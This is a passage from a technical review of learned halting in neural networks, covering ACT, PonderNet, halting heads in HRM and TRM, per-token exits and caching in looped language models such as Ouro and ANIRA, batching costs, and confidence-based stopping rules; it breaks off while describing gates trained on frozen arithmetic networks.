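The average of several outputs can be correct even when every output is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 1 and a network puts equal weight on two steps with outputs 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 1, so a loss on the average is zero and training corrects neither output. PonderNet instead averages the two squared errors, which gives 0.25, so training would keep pushing both outputs towards 1. A PonderNet also can't gain by putting 5% of its weight on a hugely inflated late output, the trick that got around Graves's expected-steps penalty, because the poor early answer's error would still have 95% of the weight in the loss.

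Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, measured the difference at a larger scale. They trained language models from scratch, with up to eight steps per token and the same PonderNet-style halting unit, but with two different losses. One loss scored only a weighted average of the states from all the steps, much as ACT does, and the other scored every step. They then ran all eight steps and read the answer from the last state alone. This raised the prediction error of the models trained on the average by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte at all four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For comparison, the smallest and largest models differed by only 0.24. In the models trained on every step, the error changed by at most 0.001.

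Averaging losses takes much more computation when a network contains several adaptive parts in a row, because the later parts have to run separately for every step at which the earlier ones might stop. ACT avoids this by passing one blended output from each part to the next. With PonderNet, two parts with ten possible steps each give 100 combinations, and five parts give 100,000. Banino and colleagues suggest making a single stopping decision for the whole input instead of one for each element of a sequence.

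### The charge that ACT's gradient is biased

Banino and colleagues also argue that ACT's gradient for the cost of computation is biased because it "can only back-propagate through the last computational step". This wording is a little misleading, since the remainder $R$ passes a gradient of $-\tau$ to every earlier score. The step count $N$, which changes in jumps, is the part of the cost that has no gradient.

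For a single input, ACT's gradient is the exact slope of the cost between jumps. But training tries to reduce the average cost over many inputs, and any small change in the weights moves some inputs across a jump. Averaging the slopes leaves out these jumps no matter how many examples one uses, so the gradient is biased, meaning that its error is systematic. In the earlier ACT example, raising the first score from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the cost from 3.2 to 2.5. This is a reduction of 3.5 per unit of score, whereas the gradient gives a reduction of 1 per unit throughout.

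PonderNet's exit probabilities change smoothly with every $\lambda_t$, so the expected loss, the divergence and the expected number of steps have exact gradients for a fixed limit $T$. If the 95% rule sets the limit instead, a jump remains, but it affects at most 5% of the weight.

It is unclear how much the bias harms ACT in practice. Figurnov and colleagues found that ignoring the jumps did not hinder training. PonderNet changes the loss, the penalty and the gradient at once, so its advantage over ACT cannot be attributed to any one of them.

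### Sampling the stop at test time

ACT works the same way in training and testing. PonderNet runs all the steps in training, but at test time it stops at random, with probability $\lambda_t$ at each step, and answers from the step where it stops. Two runs on the same input can therefore give different answers. In the example, one run in five would stop after the first step, with a loss of 1.0.

Sampling makes the average number of steps equal the expected number, 2.2 here, while a fixed threshold may not. A common deterministic rule stops once the running total of exit probabilities reaches 0.9. The totals in the example are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so this rule would always run all three steps. It would use more computation than sampling but reach a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.44.

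How well sampling works also depends on how well the model predicts from each individual step. When Wu and colleagues sampled the stopping step in a model trained on averaged states, its error rose by about 0.2 bits per byte, roughly as much as when they used only its last state.

### Results inside the training range

On Graves's parity task, Banino and colleagues compared PonderNet with ACT in the same small recurrent network, with ten runs per setting. PonderNet was more accurate, took fewer steps at test time and used less total computation in training. (They also tested it on parity strings with more bits than in training, which is a separate question.)

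PonderNet was much less sensitive to its prior than ACT was to $\tau$. Of the values of $\lambda_p$ tested, only 0.9, which gives a prior mean of about one step, prevented the network from solving the task. Setting $\lambda_p = 0.1$ gives a prior mean of ten steps, but 30 runs with this value settled at an average of about three. The paper presents this as the network overcoming its prior and finding a more efficient solution.

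The robustness is real, but it may partly reflect the penalty's small weight, $\beta = 0.01$. A halting unit with a default bias of zero starts with $\lambda_t \approx 0.5$, or about two steps on average, whatever the prior is. The penalty pulls the network only weakly towards ten steps, and even slightly worse answers at later steps would cancel that pull.

The failure at 0.9 is harder to explain by the size of the penalty. A network that always stopped at step 3 with the right answer would have a divergence of $-\ln(0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) \approx 4.7$, which adds only 0.047 to the loss, while guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Since that network would have a much lower total loss than one that guesses, training probably never reached it. Early on, when extra steps do not yet help, the prior shifts the stopping probability towards the first step. The later steps then have almost no weight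 in the expected loss, so the network learns to use them very slowly. ACT seems to get stuck in a similar way.

The second test was bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about short, simple stories. A transformer with PonderNet and the Universal Transformer, a looped transformer from 2018 that uses ACT, both solved all 20 tasks. Their average errors were 0.15% and 0.29%, with spreads of 0.9 and 1.4 points, so the difference in accuracy means little. The difference in computation was larger, with 1,658 steps for PonderNet and 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. This sixfold ratio is hard to convert into a saving in arithmetic or time because the paper doesn't explain how the steps were counted, and because the Universal Transformer can stop separately at each word position while PonderNet decides once for the whole input.

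The last task, paired associative inference, comes from *MEMO* (Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020). The network's memory holds pairs of images from 16 sequences of three. For a sequence A, B, C, it might hold A with B and, separately, B with C. Given A, the network has to link the two pairs to pick C over the third image of another sequence. On these indirect questions PonderNet scored 97.86%, averaged over three runs. The MEMO network, which learned when to stop by reinforcement learning, scored 98.26%, and the Universal Transformer 85.60%. On direct questions, where the two images are stored together, all three scored above 97%.

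The 12-point gap on indirect questions may not come from PonderNet's way of stopping, because the PonderNet model also had an added memory that the Universal Transformer lacked, and the paper took the scores of the other two models from earlier work. The paper includes the same network without adaptive computation only on parity, and it does not report how many steps that network took. These experiments show that PonderNet trains well and often with few steps, but they do not show that choosing the number of steps for each input is what helps.

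### When the prior is too weak

Wu and colleagues found that PonderNet's loss, with the original $\beta$ of 0.01, did not produce early stopping in language models. Their prior had a mean of about three steps out of eight, but the expected number of steps rose well above that during training. Even when a token was stopped as soon as its cumulative exit probability reached 5%, tokens ran for more than six steps.

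They trace this to the weights in the expected loss. Each step's loss is weighted by $p_t$, so training mostly improves the steps that already have a high halting probability. As those steps improve, they receive more probability, and the early steps fall further behind. The formula for the best exit distribution also supports this explanation. If the last step's loss is 0.05 lower, its odds rise by a factor of about 150 at $\beta = 0.01$, but only by about 1.6 at $\beta = 0.1$.

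Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 made the early steps usable. With every token forced to stop after one step, the error of the 140-million-parameter model fell from 1.71 to 1.32 bits per byte, and that of the 370-million-parameter model from 1.43 to 1.16. In the models that had learned from averaged states, the same change raised the error of the smaller model by 0.04 and left that of the larger one about the same. Both a loss at every step and a strong prior were therefore needed. The lower $\beta$ had been harmless on parity but failed here, perhaps because text prediction keeps improving slightly with more steps, whereas a parity answer can't get any better once it is right.

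### Heads that predict whether the answer is right

A halting unit can also learn a simpler task, predicting after each step whether the network's current answer is correct. Its output then estimates the probability that the answer is correct and does not affect how much each step counts in the main loss.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to HRM, a model with 27 million parameters for sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles on small coloured grids. HRM's equivalent of a step is a longer unit called a segment, which runs the model's two small networks six times in total and ends with a complete answer. The stopping decision comes between segments. Training updates the weights after every segment and carries the state over to the next one, up to 16 times for the same puzzle.

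HRM's halting unit has two outputs, a value for halting and a value for continuing. The target for halting after segment $m$ is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two values after segment $m + 1$, except at the last allowed segment, where it is the next halting value. For example, if the answer after segment 3 is wrong and the values after segment 4 are 0.7 for halting and 0.4 for continuing, the targets at segment 3 are 0 for halting and 0.7 for continuing.

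During training, HRM stops when the halting value exceeds the continuing value or when it reaches the maximum number of segments. To keep the model from stopping too early, the training procedure sometimes sets a random minimum number of segments, from two up to the maximum.

These targets don't penalize computation, so a network whose answer is correct now and would still be correct later gets the same target for both values. The advantage is that the experimenter has no time penalty to tune.

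Computing the target for the continuing value requires running the next segment, which doubles the number of passes per update. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed this value in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified successor with about 7 million parameters. TRM has a single halting output, which is trained only to predict whether the current answer is right. Training moves on to another puzzle when the estimated probability exceeds 0.5.

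In principle, the continuing value carries useful information. If the current answer is right with probability 0.6 and a later one would be right with probability 0.9, HRM's rule continues and TRM's stops. But on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard sudoku puzzles, TRM scored 87.4% without the continuing value and 86.1% with it. Jolicoeur-Martineau reads this as no significant difference. A replication in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) supports that reading. Three reruns of TRM with its official code gave 83.6% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as large as the gap between the two original scores.

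TRM's simple halting target should also avoid ACT's early trap. An untrained network gets every puzzle wrong, so its halting targets are all 0 and it runs the full number of segments. It begins stopping early only once it is solving puzzles. The drawback is that a sudoku with one wrong cell gets the same target as one with fifty, so the halting unit cannot learn that an answer is nearly finished.

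Baek and colleagues kept this kind of halting unit in GRAM, which adds learned random noise to the state so that repeated runs can explore different solutions. They describe both values but report, without giving figures, that the halting value alone "performs comparably", and their released code uses only that value. GRAM scored 86.6% on Sudoku-Extreme with one run per puzzle, averaged over three training runs, and 96.1% when it took the most common answer from 20 runs. Halting was off in these tests, so the scores don't measure accuracy under the learned halting policy.

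| Model | Continuing value | Early stopping in training | At test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | yes | yes | released code runs the maximum |
| TRM | no | yes | all 16 segments in Baek and colleagues' tests |
| GRAM | described, but not in the released code | yes | switched off in the reported tests |

### Learned stopping as a way to schedule training

In these models, learned stopping mainly determines how long training stays on one puzzle. When HRM halts, a new puzzle replaces the old one in the batch. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM uses fewer than two segments per puzzle on average when training on Sudoku-Extreme, instead of 16. It can therefore train on more than eight times as many puzzles in the same number of updates.

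How much this contributes to accuracy is less certain. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that removing early stopping from TRM's training significantly reduced accuracy on new puzzles, but gives no number, and suggests that the model then spends too long on the same examples. The effect was smaller on ARC-AGI. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found that training with learned stopping beat training with a fixed 16 segments by only a few percentage points. Both versions ran the maximum number of segments at test time.

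Another experiment in that analysis separated the effect of extra segments in training from their effect at test time. A model trained with up to 16 segments but run with only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and run with one. Running more segments at test time raised the score less. Most of the benefit of repetition therefore came from training, and a stopping rule at test time cannot affect that part.

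Wang and colleagues report that, on a larger sudoku set, learned stopping used far fewer segments than a fixed number, with similar accuracy. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that HRM's released code ignores the halting unit in evaluation and almost always runs the maximum number of segments, which keeps all the puzzles in a batch on the same segment. Ge and colleagues therefore switched the unit on at test time for sudoku. They tried two rules across a range of thresholds, stopping either when the halting value passed the threshold or when its lead over the continuing value did. The model sometimes solved puzzles after only a few segments, but neither rule was more accurate than running the maximum.

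The halting loss can also affect the rest of the network, because it trains shared weights. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compared halting-loss weights of 0 and 0.5 in a model for ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the benchmark, with early stopping on during training in both cases. When the whole model was fine-tuned on one puzzle at a time, with three matched runs per setting, it generally fitted the puzzles better without the halting loss. Keeping the loss usually helped when the model was fine-tuned on many puzzles together.

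## Stopping at a different step for each token

PonderNet, HRM and TRM make one stopping decision for a whole input. Some tokens are much easier for a language model to predict than others, so many looped language models let each token stop at its own step. This complicates attention, the part of a transformer through which tokens exchange information.

An attention layer turns each token's state into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, then updates the token's state with an average of their values, giving closer matches more weight. During generation, the model stores keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. A looped model produces new keys and values at every step. A token at step 3 normally uses the ones that earlier tokens produced at step 3, but an earlier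 token that stopped after step 1 has no keys or values for step 3.

The usual solution is to freeze the stopped token's state and let other tokens keep attending to it, using the keys and values from its last active step. If a token stopped after step $e$, a later token at step $d$ uses the stopped token's keys and values from step $\min(d, e)$.

### Three tokens that stop after steps 1, 3 and 2

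Suppose a model with a maximum of three steps generates three tokens, which stop after steps 1, 3 and 2. The table shows which cache entry each computation uses.

| Computation | Entry for token 1 | Entry for token 2 | Entry for token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1, step 1 | step 1 | | |
| Token 2, step 1 | step 1 | step 1 | |
| Token 2, step 2 | step 1 (reused) | step 2 | |
| Token 2, step 3 | step 1 (reused) | step 3 | |
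| Token 3, step 1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 |
| Token 3, step 2 | step 1 (reused) | step 2 | step 2 |

The model runs six steps in total instead of nine. A fourth token that reached step 3 would use token 1's entry from step 1, token 2's from step 3 and token 3's from step 2. Token 3 never uses token 2's step-3 entry, because token 3 stops before step 3.

Wu and colleagues found that, in simulated generation, learned stopping helped only when deeper steps reused the entries of stopped tokens. They tested three looped models of 140 to 770 million parameters, all trained with a loss at every step, and compared each with a model that had no halting unit and ran the same number of steps. With reused entries, the error was 0.019 to 0.022 bits per byte lower than the comparison model's, but it was 0.028 to 0.043 higher when stopped tokens were absent at deeper steps.

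Another option is to train the model to handle the gaps. *CHASE* (2026) does this for a looped model built on state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of a growing cache. A stopped token adds nothing to the summaries at deeper steps, and *CHASE* includes these gaps in part of the training.

### The Universal Transformer and the Depth-Adaptive Transformer

The Universal Transformer (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applies ACT separately at each position. When a position stops, the model copies that position's state forward unchanged until every position has stopped or the model reaches its maximum number of steps.

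On the bAbI questions, positions took an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 with two facts and 3.8 with three. In the three-fact stories many positions stopped after one or two steps, and only a few continued much longer. These stories are also longer, so the averages don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of length.

Dehghani and colleagues also isolated the effect of a variable step count by comparing adaptive and fixed-step models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from several sentences of context. The adaptive model took 8.2 steps on average and had a perplexity of 142 (roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between). Fixed-step models had perplexities of 202 with eight steps and 239 with nine. Accuracy differed much less, at 19% for the adaptive model, 18% for the eight-step model and 17%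 for the nine-step model. Learned stopping made translation results slightly worse, and the paper's translation scores come from models without it. Sapunov notes that later researchers often left it out of Universal Transformers.

In the Depth-Adaptive Transformer of Elbayad and colleagues, each block has its own weights for producing keys and values, so a higher block can't reuse those from a lower one. When a token stops, the model copies its last state upwards, and each higher block computes keys and values from the copy.

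Training on copied states did not improve such a model in an experiment by Elbayad and colleagues. They trained one model with every token passing through all six blocks and another with randomly sampled exits, then tested both with random exits. The model trained without copied states scored 35.5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), and the one trained with six sampled exit sequences per sentence scored 35.3. They suspect that the model can handle copied states without this training because each block adds its output to its input, which carries features from lower blocks upwards.

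Deciding after every block whether to exit gave a better trade-off between speed and translation quality than choosing the exit once, after the first block.

### Routing tokens in Mixture-of-Recursions

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, combined a looped block with routers, small trained components that assign tokens to steps. They tried two kinds of routing:

- In expert-choice routing, a router scores the active tokens before each step, and a fixed share with the highest scores continues. With three steps, the shares are all tokens, two thirds and one third.
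- In token-choice routing, the router sets each token's number of steps once, at the start.

Expert-choice routing fixes the total computation in advance, which makes training efficient. But whether a token continues depends on how its score ranks against those of other tokens, including later ones that don't exist yet during generation. An additional loss pushes the scores of selected tokens towards 1 and the rest towards 0, so that a token's own score is enough to route it.

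With three steps and equal training compute, expert-choice routing averaged 42.6% on six benchmarks, a fixed-step model 41.5% and token-choice routing 40.0%. The routed models used less compute per token, so they trained on 30 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion for the fixed-step model. When expert-choice routing also trained on only 20 billion, its average fell to 41.8%, 0.3 points above the fixed-step model, though it used a third less training compute.

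Other tokens usually still attend to a stopped one, but in the main version of Mixture-of-Recursions, tokens at each step attend only to tokens that also reached that step. In the example above, token 2 would attend only to itself at step 3. With three steps, this shrinks the cache to about two thirds of its full size. *T-LoopFormer* (2026) uses the same kind of cache.

Bae and colleagues also tested a version that stores keys and values only at step 1, which every token runs, and reuses them at all later steps. This version reduced the cache to a third of its size and scored 41.9%. When Ouro reused only first-step entries during generation, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 78.9% to 18.7%. Reusing only last-step entries left its accuracy almost unchanged. The two models probably responded differently to first-step reuse because Bae and colleagues trained theirs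 with it, whereas Ouro had learned to use separate entries for each step.

### Ouro's two-stage gate

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, far more than earlier models of this kind. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers in its shared block, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. The team began training with eight recurrent steps but cut the number to four because the loss became unstable.

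In the first stage, the gate and the language model train together. The loss is the expected loss over steps, as in PonderNet, minus a multiple of the exit distribution's entropy. Entropy is highest when every step is equally likely, so the entropy term amounts to PonderNet's penalty with a uniform prior. The term counters the feedback loop that Wu and colleagues also describe, in which late steps take up a growing share of the training signal.

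The second stage freezes the language model and trains only the gate. The target depends on how much the latest step reduced the token's prediction loss $\ell$:

$$I_t = \max(0,\; \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t), \qquad w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big)$$

Here $w_t$ is the target probability of continuing after step $t$. If the step lowered the loss by 0.1, the target is 0.99. Setting the target this way assumes that when one step helps, the next is likely to help too.

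With these constants, the target never gets near 0, the value that Zhu and colleagues describe as the signal to stop. Even a step that brings no improvement gives a target of $\sigma(-0.25) \approx 0.44$, or a stopping probability of 0.56. Ouro stops a token when its cumulative exit probability reaches a threshold. If the gate gave 0.56 at every step, the cumulative probability would be 0.56, 0.81 and 0.92 after the first three steps, so a token that gains nothing from further steps would stop after one step with a threshold of 0.5 but after three with a threshold of 0.9. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that the second stage improved accuracy at every average step count they compared.

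### ANIRA: deciding before the core runs or after each step

Ordinary text gives no independent measure of how hard each token is, so language benchmarks can't show whether extra steps go to the tokens that need them. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model called ANIRA to test this on tasks with measurable difficulty.

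In ANIRA, entry layers (the prelude) turn tokens into initial states, a core with shared weights runs up to $D$ times, and exit layers (the coda) turn the final states into predictions. Most of the test models are tiny, with 5 to 14 million parameters, one entry layer and one exit layer. $D$ is 6 in most experiments and 14 for arithmetic.

A small network called the decider sets each token's number of steps in one of two ways. In ANIRA-E (for "early"), it uses the token's state after the entry layers to fix the number before the core runs. In ANIRA-O (for "online"), it uses the token's new state after each step to compute the probability of stopping there.

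During training, ANIRA samples a step count for each token from its exit distribution $q$, freezes the token's state after that step and scores the resulting prediction. It replaces the gradient of this random choice with the gradient of a smooth approximation. The core still runs all $D$ steps during training, so ANIRA saves computation only at test time. ANIRA-E then uses the most probable step count, while ANIRA-O stops when the cumulative exit probability reaches 0.5.

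The compute penalty is the divergence of $q$ from a prior in which each further step is less likely by a factor of $b$:

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \gamma\,\big(\ln b \cdot \mathbb{E}_q[d] - H(q)\big) + \text{constant}, \qquad p(d) \propto b^{-d}$$

The first term penalizes the expected number of steps $d$, and the entropy term $H(q)$ encourages spreading probability over several steps. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, as in the graph task below, one more expected step adds about 0.07 to the loss. Setting $b = 1$ removes the first term and keeps the entropy term, as in Ouro.

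ANIRA-O can in principle imitate any ANIRA-E policy. If its core preserves the information from the entry layers and counts steps, its decider can compute ANIRA-E's early decision and stop at the planned step. Moosa and colleagues argue this using a core that passes its state through unchanged, but such a core could neither solve problems nor count steps. The imitation therefore needs spare room in the state for the entry-layer information and the step count.

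The reverse fails because ANIRA-E sets the number of steps before the core has produced any results. In a task that requires following a chain of links until a marked item appears, ANIRA-O can stop when it reaches the mark, but the only general way to know the chain's length in advance is to follow it. The entry layers may already hold all the links, but ANIRA-E has not yet done the computation needed to follow them. A decider large enough to simulate the core could predict every stopping point, but it would need as much computation as the steps it was meant to save. ANIRA's deciders have only about 8% of the model's parameters.

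### Whether harder tokens get more steps

On the algorithmic tasks, both versions used more steps on larger problems, although training included no difficulty labels. The number of steps rose with the number of operations in modular arithmetic and with the size of the graph in BREVO, a task where the model lists everything that a given node depends on. On both tasks, ANIRA-O used fewer steps for similar accuracy, as the argument above would suggest. Even so, both versions' accuracy fell sharply on problem sizes missing from training.

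In the synthetic language task, LANO, a small formal grammar defines the language, and a parser processes each string from left to right. Moosa and colleagues measured each token's difficulty by how much work the parser did at that token. They then compared difficulty with the model's expected number of steps using rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the tokens in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

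| Measure of difficulty | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in possible parses | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Additions by the parser | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Multiplications by the parser | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Completed phrases at the token | −0.26 | −0.11 |

The correlations all have the expected signs, since completed phrases resolve ambiguity. The prior here had $b = 1$, so the pattern appeared without any direct penalty on steps. But a parser tends to do more work as a string gets longer, and a plain rank correlation can't separate a token's difficulty from its position.

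ANIRA-E tracked difficulty more closely on all four measures, even though ANIRA-O can express every policy that ANIRA-E can. Training may not find a policy even when the model can represent it. The training settings may also have favoured ANIRA-E, because Moosa and colleagues tuned them for that version and reused them for ANIRA-O.

The two versions also relied on different information. In BREVO, Moosa and colleagues fitted a regression to the step counts on correct answers. Graph size accounted for 28% of the variation in ANIRA-E's step counts that no other feature explained, compared with 5% for ANIRA-O. ANIRA-O's step counts depended more on the state of the search, such as its current depth and the number of newly available nodes.

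On arithmetic and BREVO, both versions first raised their step counts during training, often close to the maximum, and reduced them once they could solve the task. In ACT, by contrast, a network can get trapped early in training because it stops running its later steps before it has learned to use them.

The pattern disappeared on natural language. Moosa and colleagues added the deciders to a looped language model with eight steps and tested it on school mathematics questions with zero, one or two added clauses. The added clauses made the questions harder, as the fixed-step model's accuracy fell from 46% to 24% and then 6%. But ANIRA-E averaged 6.1, 6.0 and 6.0 steps per answer token, and ANIRA-O averaged 4.1, 4.1 and 4.0. This is weaker evidence than the token-level measurements on LANO, because a harder question doesn't necessarily make each answer token harder. Still, the results on formal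 tasks may not carry over to text.

### Why fewer steps may not save time

A graphics processor usually generates text for many users at once. It has to load the model's weights from memory for every step, which often takes longer than the arithmetic for a single token. When it processes a batch of sequences together, it can load the weights once per step for all of them.

If the tokens in the earlier example, with exit steps 1, 3 and 2, belong to three different sequences in one batch, the average is two steps, but the batch has to run three because one token needs them. Removing the stopped tokens reduces the arithmetic at steps 2 and 3, but the processor still loads all the weights at each step. Larger batches are more likely to contain a token that needs the maximum number of steps. If each token independently has a 5% chance of needing the maximum, a batch of 32 contains at least one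 such token 81% of the time.

Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish three step counts. In a 370-million-parameter model with a maximum of eight steps, the exit distribution had a mean of 4.1 steps. The stopping rule, set to a low threshold, stopped tokens after 2.8 steps on average. A batch of 32 sequences ran for 4.4 steps.

In a model with distinct layers, tokens at different depths need different weights. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) points out that early exits then save almost nothing at moderate batch sizes, unless the system holds back the continuing tokens and processes several rounds of them together. A looped model avoids this problem because every step uses the same weights, so a token at step 1 can share a batch with another at step 3. When one token stops, a new one can take its place in the batch.

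Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis built a complete system that does this (*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, 2026). The gate's output arrives only at the end of a step, which would otherwise leave the processor idle while the software assembles the next batch. They let the gate decide one step earlier, so the software can prepare the next batch while the current step runs. With Ouro, the system achieved up to 99% of the speedup they estimated to be available.

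The possible speedup depends on the architecture, because every token has to pass through the entry and exit layers. In a model with two entry layers, a four-layer core and two exit layers, halving the core's steps from four to two reduces the total from 20 layers to 12, which makes the model at most 1.67 times faster. Other overheads can reduce the speedup further. In a small arithmetic model that Popescu and colleagues timed, cutting the average from 6 steps to 1.26 made it only 1.36 times faster. In Schwethelm and colleagues' system, early stopping doesn't change the time spent processing the prompt. If that takes 30% of the total and generation becomes twice as fast, the whole request is only 1.54 times faster.

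## How much computation learned stopping saves

Any stopping rule can save computation by stopping sooner and getting more answers wrong. Researchers therefore usually compare stopping rules by plotting accuracy against the average number of steps.

### Accuracy against average steps

Most stopping rules have a threshold. A gate, for example, stops once its cumulative exit probability reaches the threshold. Almost every input stops after one step when the threshold is near 0, and runs to the maximum number of steps when it is 1. Each threshold gives an average number of steps and an accuracy, so varying it traces a curve of accuracy against average steps without changing the network's weights.

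One stopping rule is better than another if its curve of accuracy against average number of steps is higher everywhere. If the curves cross, the better rule depends on how much computation is available.

A learned stopping rule also has to be more accurate than a constant number of steps at the same average computation. Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model scores 41.2%, 60.4%, 66.7% and 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, when it runs one, two, three and four steps for every question. Running a random half of the questions for two steps and the rest for three would average 2.5 steps and score about 63.6%. A learned rule that also averages 2.5 steps must score higher than that to show that it stops the right questions early.

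At an average of 2.5 steps, Zhu and colleagues report about 64% accuracy for Ouro's gate after the first training stage and 66% after the second. The first-stage gate is barely better than the random split, although they describe its advantage over a constant step count as substantial. The second-stage gate is about 2.4 points better. It was the most accurate rule they tried at every average step count, but an untrained rule, which stops when the network's state changes little from one step to the next, came within one or two points of it at two to three steps.

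### Stopping on confidence or on convergence

Untrained stopping rules use quantities that the network already produces. Confidence rules stop when the current answer looks certain. They can use the highest probability, the gap between the two highest scores (the margin), or the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one answer dominates. Convergence rules stop when the latest step has changed little, which can mean a small change in the state, the scores or the probabilities. The change in probabilities is usually measured by the KL divergence of the new probabilities from those at the previous step.

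Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the network gives the first a probability of 0.5 after step 1, 0.9 after step 2 and 0.92 after step 3. A confidence rule with a threshold of 0.8 stops at step 2. The KL divergence between each step's prediction and the previous one is about 0.37 at step 2 and 0.002 at step 3, so a convergence rule with a threshold of 0.01 stops at step 3. Because it compares two steps, a convergence rule cannot stop at step 1. Either rule can fail, because a network can be confident in a wrong answer or converge on one.

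### How a gate shapes the states it chooses among

PonderNet-style training weights the loss at each step by the probability of exiting there, so the network learns little about answering at steps where the gate rarely exits. Popescu and colleagues argue that this makes failures hard to diagnose. When a gate saves little computation, it may be exiting later than necessary despite good early states, or training may have left the early states useless.

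To separate these explanations, they trained networks with no gate and with the same loss weights for every input:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t\,\ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at step $t$ and $\pi_t$ is its fixed weight. Uniform weights are the same for every step. With a rate of 0.3 and six steps, geometric weights are 0.30, 0.21, 0.147, 0.103, 0.072 and 0.168, where the last step takes the remainder. This training makes the network give an answer at every step, and a confidence or convergence rule determines afterwards where to stop. The idea has precedents in early-exit networks, which also train every exit with weights that don't depend on a gate, as Wu and colleagues point out.

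Both kinds of rule depend on this training. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested a confidence rule on two models, with maximums of four and eight steps, that had been trained only on the loss at the last step. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the models stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 steps on average and answered 4% and 1% of questions correctly, compared with about 80% when they ran every step. *CHASE* likewise found that its looped models predicted text very badly after fewer than four steps until further training included the earlier steps.

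### Modular arithmetic

Popescu and colleagues' main test is an arithmetic task in which every result is the remainder after division by 23. Expressions put each operator before its operands, so "+ × 3 9 4" means 3 × 9 + 4 = 31, and the answer is 8. The expressions have up to ten operations, and the input doesn't separately indicate their length. The networks have a shared block of four layers and run for up to six steps.

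The table gives the lowest average number of steps at which each method reached a target accuracy. Each figure is the mean of three training runs. The jointly trained gates, linear or two-layer, use the same uniform or geometric distribution as a prior.

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometric weights | constant steps | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed geometric weights | margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
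| Geometric prior, joint | linear gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Geometric prior, joint | two-layer gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed uniform weights | constant steps | 4.50 | 6.00 | not reached |
| Fixed uniform weights | margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Uniform prior, joint | linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Uniform prior, joint | two-layer gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |

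With fixed geometric weights, confidence rules reached 99% accuracy at about 1.5 steps. The linear gate with the matching prior needed 2.8 steps to reach 95% and never reached 98%. Confidence rules based on entropy or the highest probability did about as well as those based on the margin.

Even with a constant number of steps, the network trained with fixed geometric weights reached 95% at 2.5 steps, fewer than the gates needed in their own networks, so its states were better even without a stopping rule. The margin rule then reduced this to about 1.4 steps. Choosing the number of steps for each input therefore also saved a lot, but this choice did not have to be learned.

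The averages may exclude failed runs. A constant step count is a whole number, and three whole numbers can't average 2.5 or 3.5. The reported spread of 0.71 fits two runs that differed by one step, so a third run probably missed the target and was left out of the average. The same may have happened in other rows.

Popescu and colleagues reported the best of several penalty weights $\beta$ for each kind of gate, which gave the gates an advantage. But they tried no $\beta$ above 0.1 with the geometric prior. A larger $\beta$ keeps the exit distribution closer to the prior, so the loss weights behave more like fixed ones. This might have improved the states, though at high values the gate would stop nearly every input at the same step.

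The gates learned to give harder expressions more steps, but this didn't help much because the later states were often inaccurate too. One jointly trained network had an accuracy of 76.1% after all six steps. When its gate decided when to stop, it took an average of 1.59 steps and its accuracy was only 0.7 points lower, at 75.4%. A network trained with fixed geometric weights scored 100% after six steps.

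The fixed weights also need to be chosen carefully, because rates of 0.5 and 0.7 put so much weight on the first step that later states got worse and the highest accuracy fell.

The gap was smaller on parity, with strings of 1 to 40 bits in both training and testing. With uniform weights, a confidence rule and the linear gate both scored 99.6%, but the rule used 1.30 steps and the gate used 1.77. With geometric weights, the rule scored 99.0% in 1.24 steps and the gate scored 98.8% in 1.42, and that difference in steps is within the variation between runs. The two-layer gates were about as accurate but used more than two steps.

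### New gates on frozen networks

To check whether the gates were too simple or had not trained for long enough, Popescu and colleagues froze trained arithmetic networks, including the output layer, and trained new gates on top. The new gates could choose among the networks' states but no longer change them. The team tried linear and two-layer gates, with either PonderNet's loss or a target based on how much the next step would reduce the error, as in Ouro's second stage.

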